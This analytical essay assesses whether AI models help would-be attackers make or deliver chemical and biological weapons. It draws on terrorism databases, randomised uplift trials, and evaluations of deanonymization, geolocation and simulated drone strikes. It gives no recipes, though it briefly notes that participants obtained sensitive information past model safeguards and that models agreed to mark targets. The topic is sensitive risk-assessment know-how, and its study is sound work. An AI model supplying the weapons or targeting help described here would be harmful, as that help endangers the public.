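Most plots that reached an attack killed few people or none. Binder found deaths from the CBRN material in only 65 of the 284 attacks, or 23% (his report gives 31.3%, which doesn't match his own counts). At least 546 people died in 35 years, an average of fewer than two per attack. On these numbers, the biggest drop-off in chemical terrorism comes after the perpetrators have some sort of weapon. That could mean that delivery is hard, but it could equally mean that the material was weak or that the attackers never wanted mass deaths. For instance, all 22 anti-abortion events in the database count as attacks, and probably few of them were meant to kill large numbers of people.

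The injury total needs more caution. Binder gives at least 5,845 injuries from all 284 attacks. Japan's official figures for Tokyo and Matsumoto alone come to more than 5,940, so the database must use a much lower number for Tokyo. Any average of injuries per attack depends heavily on how one counts the injuries from the 1995 Tokyo attack.

These counts can't be turned into a chance of success at each stage, like the ones in the invented chain. START's *UWT Program Lead Presents on Terrorist CBRN Plot Interdiction* summarises a 2024 talk in which Binder counted 308 failed or abandoned plots against 283 attacks. He knows of only 32 plots that the perpetrators gave up, and police probably stopped many of the others. When police arrest someone who is still buying materials, we don't learn whether that person could have made or delivered a weapon. The counts therefore reflect both how hard each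 stage is and how likely plotters are to be caught there, and police have more time to act in the early stages.

Data on biological weapons is so sparse that people rely on judgement. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) gives what it calls notional ratings, which are informed guesses, for a six-step chain. It rates the chance of success as low for creating a pathogen and for testing it, medium for dispersal, and high for the idea and the biological data. By these ratings, making the agent is a bigger obstacle than delivering it, and both are much bigger obstacles than design.

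### From this record to AI

Earlier predictions of mass-casualty terrorism were inaccurate. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior public figures and political scientists forecast after the Tokyo attack that terrorists would carry out a mass-casualty CBRN attack within five or ten years. According to Bergen, the fear grew after September 2001, when the anthrax letters seemed to show that terrorists now had such weapons. Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over weapons that Saddam Hussein did not have, and the war helped create the group that later set off the chlorine bombs.

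Even so, Bergen thinks AI and synthetic biology will likely let terrorists create pathogens in a way that earlier militants could not. He points out that terrorists are often well educated. In a 2006 study of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, he and Swati Pandey found that more than half had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. He also cites a July 2026 test by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, in which 15 of 27 AI models gave information about such weapons beyond what was publicly available, and mentions 16 new viruses, none of them a pathogen, that Stanford scientists designed with AI and then made.

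Aum's biological programme failed even though the group had educated scientists. None of the groups above failed for lack of a new agent, since they all chose known ones. AI that invents agents would therefore increase what skilled people could do without removing the obstacle that stopped these groups. Bergen also takes the present warnings more seriously because they come from AI executives and not from politicians. That seems a weak reason, because the executives know their models well but have no special knowledge of what terrorists can do in a laboratory or whether they want to try.

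Past failures are also weak evidence that future plots will fail. Aum and al-Qaeda made the most serious non-state attempts at biological weapons, and two cases are too few to support much of a conclusion. Even if each group had had a 50% chance of success, there would have been a 25% chance that both failed. Al-Qaeda also lost its laboratory to an invasion.

The database leaves out plots that were never discovered, and those that ended early are the easiest to miss. Binder noted that many known plots came to light through chance encounters with the police, and suspects that some people who carried out conventional attacks had first looked into CBRN weapons and given up. If many plots ended early and went undiscovered, choosing, acquiring and making an agent stop more people than the database suggests, and delivery stops a smaller share of all who start. A successful attack is harder to overlook,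 although the Rajneeshees' attack was blamed on poor kitchen hygiene for a year.

A preference for familiar methods may explain more about why plots fail than any technical barrier does. At least 12 of the 32 plots that perpetrators abandoned became conventional ones. An Islamic State cell in Sydney in 2017 gave up a chemical plan, tried to put a bomb on an aircraft, then went back to chemicals before police stopped it. Guns and vehicles need little preparation, and Bergen cites other researchers who expect terrorists to adopt technology once it is accessible and reliable, rather than pioneer it. Even the deadliest poisoners tend to be unsophisticated. Binder found 12 lone criminals since 1932 who each killed five or more people with CBRN materials, and only one was known to have an advanced education. Together they killed 203 people, an average of 17 each, which is more than the 14 killed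 in the Tokyo sarin attack.

AI could strengthen this pull toward conventional attacks by making them even easier, or weaken it by making chemical and biological weapons look feasible to plotters who would otherwise have given up. Neither effect would show up in the database, because it ends in mid-2024 and almost everyone in it worked without AI.

The record suggests that groups seeking biological weapons got stuck more on production than on design. Delivery is a serious second obstacle, but hardly any group has reached it with a working agent. Chemical plots tended to fail at later stages than biological ones, since many groups obtained something toxic but few killed many people with it. How much AI lowers the production barrier for biological weapons depends on whether a model can supply the practical skill that Aum's biologists lacked, which past cases cannot show.

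## What do controlled studies show about AI's help with making a weapon?

Researchers have run several uplift trials, which directly test whether a model can supply missing skill. They give the model to some people but not others, then compare how well the two groups do on tasks that stand in for parts of making a weapon. The main results range from no measurable benefit to a fourfold one. Much of that spread seems to come from differences in the tasks, because some trials with different results used the same models.

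### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, usually novices, and randomly assign them to work with or without AI. If participants could choose, the most motivated might all pick AI, which would make it look more helpful than it is. Random assignment spreads such differences across both groups, more evenly when more people take part.

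The comparison group normally keeps ordinary internet access, since an attacker without a chatbot would still have a search engine. Keeping that group from using AI is harder now that search engines answer many questions with it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) blocked AI tools with firewalls, but four people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally.

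The participants do a harmless proxy task, such as writing a plan, solving a problem on a computer or carrying out a laboratory procedure that needs similar skills. The people scoring the work should not know which group it came from. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, two couriers collected samples under code names and mixed the groups together before anyone assessed them. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, though, and their expectations may affect how well they do.

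The choice of proxy limits what a trial can show. A written plan shows whether AI helps people find and organise information, but experts have to guess whether the plan would work. Computer tasks avoid this problem because they have correct answers, but they cover only the steps done on a computer. Laboratory trials show whether people can do the handwork, but they are slow. METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation whose staff helped run the trial by Hong and colleagues, put the trial's cost at $1.9 million and its staffing at four people for over a year. AI companies launched four new leading models during the trial.

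### The first planning trials

In an early study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND had small teams plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, there were 15 teams and no significant difference in how viable their plans were (p = 0.64). If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 64% of the time.

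Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge, is slightly less reassured by the same exercise. She notes that the models gave guidance on choosing an agent, delivery methods and operational planning, though they did not write out detailed weaponisation instructions. The exercise used models from the summer of 2023 and had 15 teams, too few to detect anything but a large effect, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

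Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2025 and got a different result. The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (a safety report released with the models) describes the exercise. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

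The internet group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each give or take 11 to 13 points. The Opus 4 group's average was about 2.5 times the internet group's. All participants still made critical errors.

Anthropic concluded that an uplift of up to 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable and that a fivefold uplift would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8-fold, but close enough that the company released the model with stricter safeguards. The fivefold threshold was an odd choice for this trial because the internet group scored 25%, so even a perfect plan would have scored only four times as much. Such a ratio depends heavily on how badly the comparison group does. The groups were also small, and the system card does not mention random assignment.

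### Novices in a real laboratory

Between June and August 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience access to a fully equipped biology laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to work out which materials and equipment to use. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

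The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, these tasks stand in for the laboratory work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Forecasters had predicted a higher rate for the AI group.

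The ratio of those two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. With two more successes, the AI group would have had the higher success rate.

The trial was too small because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the lower rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

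The secondary results favour AI somewhat. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks (the three core ones plus two simpler ones), though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the work was divided into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A model that pooled all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold benefit on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, but Hong and colleagues added this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

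This is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not greatly improve what novices could do in the laboratory, though they may have helped modestly. The study covers only part of production. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into a single project.

### The same models on computer tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published the same month. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology tasks relevant to weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Expert scores were available for four of the task sets, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three.

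The models alone often did even better than the participants using them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the participants were not getting the most out of the models. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The design was looser than the laboratory trial's. Ten people without science backgrounds alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it, so each person could at least be compared with themselves. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most of them did a single task. A few participants found some of the questions online. In one of the hardest task sets, both groups received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues think this probably reduced the measured benefit.

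Both trials included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, although few people in the computer trial used Opus 4. A large difference in model quality therefore can't explain why one trial found a fourfold gain and the other found no significant gain.

### Planning trials in 2026

Later planning trials used newer models, and some used participants with more training. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no weapons background, to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus already described in print. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Twelve people working with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and ten working with the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than six people with only the internet.

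Nobody produced a complete protocol, and all but two people had at least four critical failures. Reducing the average from 6.6 critical failures to 4.3 still leaves a plan that fails, though a skilled person might find and fix the remaining ones by trial and error. The results are also noisy. In a previous trial, people using Claude Opus 4.5, an even older model, averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group, though they could spread the same 16 hours over four days rather than three.

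Anthropic has since judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if used without safeguards. The company still placed the model below the threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the next version, Mythos 5.1, and objected that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons.

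*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* describes a far larger exercise, run by researchers at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights. The 527 participants, most of whom had taken a college course or two in a relevant subject, wrote attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some had an unreleased AI model from the start. Others had only a search engine at first, and some of them came back on another day to improve their plans with the model's help. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used AI.

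To count as material uplift, a gain had to be statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans showed such a gain, and the biological plans benefited least. After Amazon changed the model's training and filters, a repeat of the test found no material uplift.

This suggests that AI does not always help with planning. Experts rated the model's teaching at least as good as an expert's in 19% of the biological plans and 69% of the chemical ones, but neither field met the standard for material uplift. Anthropic's 2.5-fold result came from a different model, far fewer people and a test without these requirements. Neither result is a reliable general measure of how much AI helps with planning.

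The most recent trial is also one of the smallest. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test the company ran shortly before releasing Beam, its first open-weight model. Twenty people without science degrees had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus from the past. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model already available from the Chinese company Moonshot.

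The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group averaged 6.6. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection accepts that the difference isn't statistically significant but concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift.

The trial was designed to measure marginal risk against another open-weight model. It had no internet-only group, so it can't measure uplift over the internet. But scores can't fall below zero, so Beam can't have raised these ten people's average score by more than 0.4 points. That gives Reflection's conclusion some support for Beam. It has less support for Kimi K3, where the result depends on whether the person who scored 56 would have done well anyway. People with more time, or with the internet as well as a model, might also have got further.

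### Why paper and bench give different answers

The trials disagree partly because they were scored differently. Anthropic's graders in 2025 gave credit for parts of a plan, while the laboratory trial's main measure counted only people who finished all three tasks. The laboratory results for partial progress also tended to favour AI. The planning trials look much like the laboratory one on complete success, since nobody in Anthropic's trials wrote a plan free of critical errors. Partial credit counts small improvements that make no difference to an attacker who still fails.

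Small improvements could still compound over a series of steps. If AI raised a novice's chance of success at each of three steps by a quarter, about the gain seen in cell culture, the chance of completing all three would nearly double (1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 ≈ 1.95). The confidence interval in the trial by Hong and colleagues is wide enough to include an increase of that size.

The tasks also differ in how much of the work a user can hand to the model. On the computer tasks, the models alone often beat the assisted novices, so the novices would often have done well to submit a model's answer unchanged. In the laboratory, they had to carry out each step themselves. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Watching someone use sterile technique may teach it better than reading about it.

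Novices are also poor at noticing a model's mistakes. In the DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

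METR suggests that such trials may underestimate what people could do outside them. For instance, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, though the models could have examined one, and people may get better at using AI with months of practice. But participants who used AI more or uploaded more pictures did no better in cell culture, so lack of practice is only a possible explanation.

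### Does tacit knowledge still protect?

The laboratory result seems to support the view that the need for hands-on skill keeps novices from making biological weapons. Two months before that result came out, the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) disputed this view, arguing that safety assessments give too much weight to tacit knowledge as a barrier.

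Brent and McKelvey use past cases to identify what makes a technical project succeed, and they argue that a language model can put those things into words. Their examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself complex chemistry and built a bomb, and scientists' efforts to document the steps for making viruses. They then questioned three models from 2024 about making a live virus, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that models can already guide a motivated person to a biological weapon.

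However, people can have accurate instructions and still fail to carry them out. The novices in the laboratory had newer models than those three, along with equipment and materials that a terrorist would have to find, but about 95% of them failed. The Norwegian case also involves chemistry, where Danzig thought a trained person could follow a recipe. It shows only that one determined man succeeded, not how many others tried and failed.

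But the same trial partly supports Brent and McKelvey. Cell culture was supposed to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the novices with only the internet managed it, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a similar surprise in a 2024 laboratory pilot. It found no uplift from AI, but everyone did well, even those without it. The tasks were fairly basic and only eight people took part, so this is weak evidence at most.

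Poor manual skill only partly explains the novices' failures. The wrong sequences and materials in the DNA assembly task were errors of information, and newer models may make fewer of them. Reflection tested 13 open-weight models on a related computer task, designing DNA fragments, and 11 of them solved all ten problems at least once in three tries. Nobody has shown that this would help more novices complete the laboratory version.

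A terrorist might also be more persistent than a paid volunteer. The participants had eight weeks and could not study the tasks outside the sessions. Aum's biologists had about five years, but they still failed.

The evidence on both sides comes from old models. Brent and McKelvey used models from 2024, and the laboratory trial used models from the middle of 2025. Since then, the length of software task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, has grown many times over. The models' age weakens the reassuring result more than the warning, because the successors of a model that could give accurate guidance in 2024 are probably at least as good. But this doesn't settle the dispute, because if the remaining obstacle is manual skill, better written guidance may not remove it. METR suggests running laboratory trials about every six months so that policy doesn't depend on one result.

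If tacit knowledge is less of a barrier to making biological weapons than people assumed, novices with only the internet would also get further than expected. The total risk would be higher, but some of it would exist without AI.

### Tools that design molecules and organisms

The trials so far have tested general language models, not the specialised design tools that might help someone invent a new agent. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), a well-known warning about chemical weapons, describes how software made for finding medicines proposed toxic molecules. Sundaram accepts this but points out that plenty of toxic chemicals are already well known and that the software did not account for practical matters such as stability.

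For biology, Sundaram summarises a March 2025 report by the US National Academies, which concluded that current or near-term tools could design harmful molecules such as toxins but could not make a known pathogen more harmful or create a new virus. The 16 new viruses from Stanford show that the conclusion about new viruses is already out of date. The report's other main point was that better design tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a design into a physical product.

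Making and testing each design takes a laboratory and people who can run it. A tool that suggests a thousand candidates can add to that work unless it predicts well enough which few are worth making.

Better designs do save time, though, for people who already have a laboratory. Anthropic reports that its protein design experts sped up parts of the drug design process about tenfold with Claude Mythos 5. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how general-purpose AI agents can increasingly run design software by themselves, which lets experts test and improve far more designs. This is the clearest case of AI extending what experts can do. Agents could also help less skilled users run the software, as Sandbrink feared, but those users would still have to make what it designed.

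Automation is starting to make it easier to turn a design into a product. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing code for laboratory robots and on two DNA design tasks. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three tasks. In three follow-up experiments, a robot ran code written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and assembled DNA with the expected sequences. DNA assembly is a single routine step, and automating it requires a robot, but it is one of the steps that most novices failed in the laboratory trial.

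### Which stages the trials cover

| Trial | Who took part | What they did | Stages covered | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Wrote attack plans | Planning of a whole attack | On paper |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8–10 | Wrote acquisition plans | Acquisition and production, on paper | No |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | Part of production | No |
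| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer tasks | Research and laboratory knowledge | No |
| Anthropic, 2026 | PhD-level biologists | Wrote protocols | Production, on paper | No |
| *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*, 2026 | 527 people with little training | Wrote attack plans | Acquisition to delivery, on paper | On paper |
| Reflection, 2026 | 20 novices | Wrote reconstruction plans | Production, on paper | No |

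Most of the evidence is about production, and nearly all of it is about biology. It also covers novices much more than experts. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with expert teams but warns that these will be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new.

None of these trials had anyone physically deliver anything, even a harmless substitute. The Amazon and Nemesys exercise comes closest, since participants had to plan the delivery and experts estimated how likely each plan was to succeed, up to and including delivery. For plans written or revised with AI, the average estimate was 7% for biological weapons, 8% for nuclear, 11% for chemical and 23% for radiological. Because each estimate covers the whole plan, a biological plan might score 7% because the experts doubted that the person could make the agent or that the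 person could spread it.

The experts' estimates are also guesses about rare events. They gave the chemical plans about the same chance of causing at least 100 casualties as of reaching delivery, as though almost any chemical weapon that reached its target would hurt that many people. In START's data, fewer than a quarter of actual CBRN attacks killed anyone with the material. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the experts' scenarios were built around mass casualties and their casualty count includes injuries. Still, the experts may have underrated how often an attack that reaches its target does little harm.

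## What can AI do for targeting and delivery in tests?

Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing people's targeting or drone work for a weapon with and without AI. The public evidence on targeting and delivery comes mostly from tests of models working alone. The main source is a set of evaluations released on 10 September 2026 by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The evaluations cover identifying and locating people from traces they leave online, and writing flight software for a simulated drone with a conventional weapon.

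Anthropic compared four of its own models with Kimi K3, the open-weight model from Moonshot. Both companies have released newer models since.

| Model | Photos: median error | Posts: median error | Strike test: easiest setting | Strike test: vehicle at road speed | Strike test: all nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 21.7 km | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 20.1 km | 70% | 20% | 13% |
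| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 20.9 km | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 26.4 km | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 31.3 km | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

### Locating people

Anthropic argues that this is worth testing because the effort of searching data protects most people better than secrecy does. A lot of revealing data is public or for sale, but searching it takes an analyst many hours.

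In one test, models read invented social media posts from two fictional protest movements and had to identify which accounts belonged to the same person. Models lost points for both missed links and false ones. The 200 tasks also included sorting people by their importance to an investigation, and Mythos Preview did best overall. Kimi K3 linked accounts about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones. A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which a person would need two and a half hours just to read. Mythos Preview finished in about 11 minutes. The posts, written by another model, were repetitive and unnatural, so Anthropic treats the scores as a comparison between models and not as a measure of real-world performance.

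In a separate study of real accounts, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) report that an AI agent with internet access identified pseudonymous users of the Hacker News forum with high precision, matching work that would take a human investigator hours. One author works at Anthropic, but most are at ETH Zurich.

Anthropic gave the models 6,000 social media photos and asked where each was taken. Half of Mythos Preview's guesses were within 37 km. The only human comparison comes from data others collected on GeoGuessr, an online game where players guess locations from street-level images. Players in the top division had a median error of 151 km. Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman performance on outdoor photos, which seems plausible, although the players and the models saw different pictures. The players could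 also look around the scene, while the models had a single still image.

The models also tried to locate the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from a week of their posts, using an old public dataset with the names removed. Median errors ranged from about 20 to 31 km, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York. For 135 of these users, or 8%, at least one of six models guessed a location within a kilometre of home, though Anthropic attributes 23 of these to luck. Even the remaining 112 is an overestimate of what a searcher could do, because someone with six different answers would not know which one was right.

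These abilities matter a great deal for surveillance and the safety of dissidents, but less for mass-casualty weapons. An investigator can use a location estimate that is off by 20 km to decide which city to search, but that error is far too large for aiming a weapon. Groups that want to hurt many people also tend to choose places rather than individuals, and places like the Tokyo subway, which Aum Shinrikyo attacked, are easy to find without AI. Anthropic notes that its tests mostly resemble finding people in large cities for further monitoring, and that it leaves pinpointing someone on a battlefield in near-real time to future research.

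### Flight software for a simulated strike

In the strike test, a model wrote terminal guidance software for a simulated drone attacking a vehicle and had 12 launches to improve it. Anthropic repeated this five times in each of nine settings, for 540 launches per model. The score was the share of launches that hit.

Opus 5 hit on 20% of launches overall, and hit rates fell steeply as the conditions became more realistic. It hit a parked, conspicuous vehicle on 80% of launches, but only 47% when the vehicle moved at road speed. Those two settings account for about 76 of its roughly 108 hits, and its hit rate across the other seven was about 8%. No model hit consistently in the hardest settings. Kimi K3 had about nine hits in total, nearly all on the parked vehicle.

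The overall percentages depend on how many hard settings Anthropic included, so a different mix would have given different averages. They also count a model's early attempts along with its later ones, so Opus 5's 20% is not the hit rate of its finished software. The 12 launches in a run share much of their code, so the evidence is closer to 45 independent trials per model than to 540. The gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 is too large for the smaller number of independent trials to matter much, but the gap between Mythos Preview's 13% and Mythos 5's 10% could easily be noise.

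Two further tests showed a similar pattern. In dropping a simulated payload near a stationary target, every model succeeded on at least 83% of flights. On the hardest version of that test, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% and no other model exceeded 7%. In a test of navigating to a destination, every model except Sonnet 5 managed the easiest version, and none managed the hardest.

The open-weight model, Kimi K3, trailed Opus 5 by different amounts on different tasks. Opus 5's strike rate was more than 12 times Kimi K3's, but in the payload test with a slowly moving target, Opus 5 succeeded on 76% of flights and Kimi K3 on 53%. In locating people from their posts, the difference was only a few kilometres. A single figure for how far open-weight models are behind would therefore be misleading here. Anthropic's models also ranked differently across tasks. The Mythos models were far better than Opus 5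 at working out where photographs were taken but worse at the strike test, so a developer can't safely infer one of these abilities from another.

### Floor or ceiling

The drone tests took place entirely in simulation. Anthropic says the simulation's simplified graphics made the work easier in some ways and harder in others, so it is unclear whether the results overstate or understate the model's ability. The model also started with the target already picked out. Nobody had to buy parts, build a drone or obtain explosives, and Anthropic expects materials and manufacturing to remain an important constraint for now. The evaluations had no human comparison group, and Anthropic acknowledges that they did not measure uplift directly.

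The weapons in these tests were also conventional, so even a perfect score would not show that AI helps anyone deliver a chemical or biological agent.

Anthropic nonetheless thinks the results are "better interpreted as a floor rather than a ceiling", because the models worked alone in a sealed environment with a fixed number of launches, and a motivated person would have more resources. To argue that the threat is real, the company relies on its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) rather than on simulation. The report lists conventional weapons development among the kinds of misuse Anthropic has disrupted.

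The floor argument is reasonable for a skilled engineer who uses the model as an assistant, but weaker for a novice, because adding a person does not always raise the score, as the computer trial by Zhang and colleagues showed. The argument also does not cover hardware, where software that works in a simulator may fail because of conditions the simulator leaves out.

Anthropic designed and ran these tests. It also used the post reporting the results to argue for protecting democracies' advantage in AI chips, partly because of what Chinese open-weight models could do. Its own models got the most worrying scores, so the results don't look self-serving, but it would still be better if someone else repeated the tests.

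### Tests by other organisations

Drone-Bench is the closest thing to an outside check. Andon Labs' *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding* describes the benchmark as independent but based on the company's work with Anthropic. Andon Labs ran the tests itself and did not give Anthropic access to them.

The task in Drone-Bench is to find a particular person in an office and follow them with a drone, which is surveillance and involves no weapon. Andon Labs split the task into five parts and used coding agents to write a reference solution for each. A model passes a part if it does at least as well as the reference solution. Unlike the strike test, Drone-Bench therefore has a standard set by people, though they were AI specialists with AI help, not roboticists.

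Claude Fable 5 did best of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It passed four of the five parts in at least one of ten simulated runs, but its average performance passed only three. According to Anthropic, models can do a task consistently about six months after they can first do it once. On a real drone, Fable 5 followed a person more closely than the reference solution did, but it could not get from room to room and flew into a wall that it mistook for a doorway. Small errors in its map of the office had compounded in the later parts. A model that is good at four of the five parts can therefore still fail the whole task, and it could succeed quite suddenly once the last part improves.

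The South Korean company NAVER ran a fully independent test. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) had ten models fly a drone to everyday objects such as a chair or a car. The models chose each movement instead of writing software in advance. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, completing 64% of its simulated flights. It completed 87.5% when the object was visible and still, and 47.5% when the object was moving and out of view at the start. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, completed 39%. Opus 5, which led Anthropic's strike test, completed 46%, behind three other models.

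Park and colleagues also flew real drones, and the results broadly matched the simulations, although delays and hardware limits mattered more in real flight. This gives some support for using simulation, but only for slow civilian flying.

The leading models recognised the objects but often decided too slowly to keep up with a moving one. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* similarly concludes that, in military use, general-purpose AI does not yet match human drone operators, and that the most capable models are too slow for many tasks and too large to run on small drones. Models that are poor pilots can still write useful software, as in the strike test, where the model had finished writing it before each launch.

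Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested whether leading models were willing to mark targets in drone and satellite images. They usually agreed, but the firm did not measure their accuracy.

Governments have published much less on targeting and delivery. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. The model trailed there too, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The published work that UK AISI lists on its website includes tests on hacking, chemistry and biology, and persuasion, but none on targeting or drone guidance. Armed forces have obvious reasons to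 run such tests and keep the results secret, so the absence of public results is weak evidence that governments haven't run them.

### Why these scores can't be ranked against the biology trials

Opus 5's 20% is a share of simulated launches by a model with no person involved, while the 5.2% of novices who completed the core laboratory tasks with AI is a share of people who did physical work. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that AI is better at delivery than at production. The 5.2% also means little unless it is compared with the 6.6% who succeeded with only the internet.

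The strike test has no equivalent of that 6.6%, so Anthropic's result doesn't show how much of the 20% is uplift. If a hobbyist programmer could also reach 20% in Anthropic's simulator without AI, the model would save that person time but would not let them do anything new. If the hobbyist would never hit the target without AI, the whole 20% might be uplift.

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) was a small experiment that compared people working on a robot with and without AI. Eight employees with little robotics experience were split at random into two teams, and each team tried to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the team without it completed six. On the tasks that both finished, the team with Claude took about half as long. Neither team got the dog to fetch the ball by itself. With two teams and one day, the experiment is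 closer to a demonstration than a trial, and the organisers gave the team without Claude a hint after watching it struggle. That team's members also used Claude every day at work, so losing it suddenly probably widened the gap.

Less than a year later, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, gave most of the same tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 with almost no human help. The model finished four tasks in a total of under ten minutes, where one earlier team had taken about three hours and the other about six. It still couldn't nudge the ball back to the start, which people could do with a hand controller after some practice. For programming a robot, what a model can do alone seems a fair guide to how much it could help someone. The model still lacked the last bit of physical control, as did many of the novices in the laboratory.

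Biology tests don't always include a comparison group either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, cites a recent Anthropic exercise in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on a research problem about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, though none of the reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. This estimate is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it does quantify the model's help, which the drone evaluations don't.

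Whether AI looks further along in biology or in targeting and delivery depends on the kind of test. In tests of models alone, biology looks further along. o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting in 2025, while the best model in the strike test missed four times out of five in 2026. In tests with people, delivery looks further along, because AI roughly halved the time that a few non-experts needed to program a robot but gave laboratory novices no significant advantage.

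## What does drone warfare show about delivery?

Unlike simulated launches, the war in Ukraine can show how often a weapon hits people who are hiding, moving or jamming its radio link, because both armies fly attack drones in huge numbers and film many of the results.

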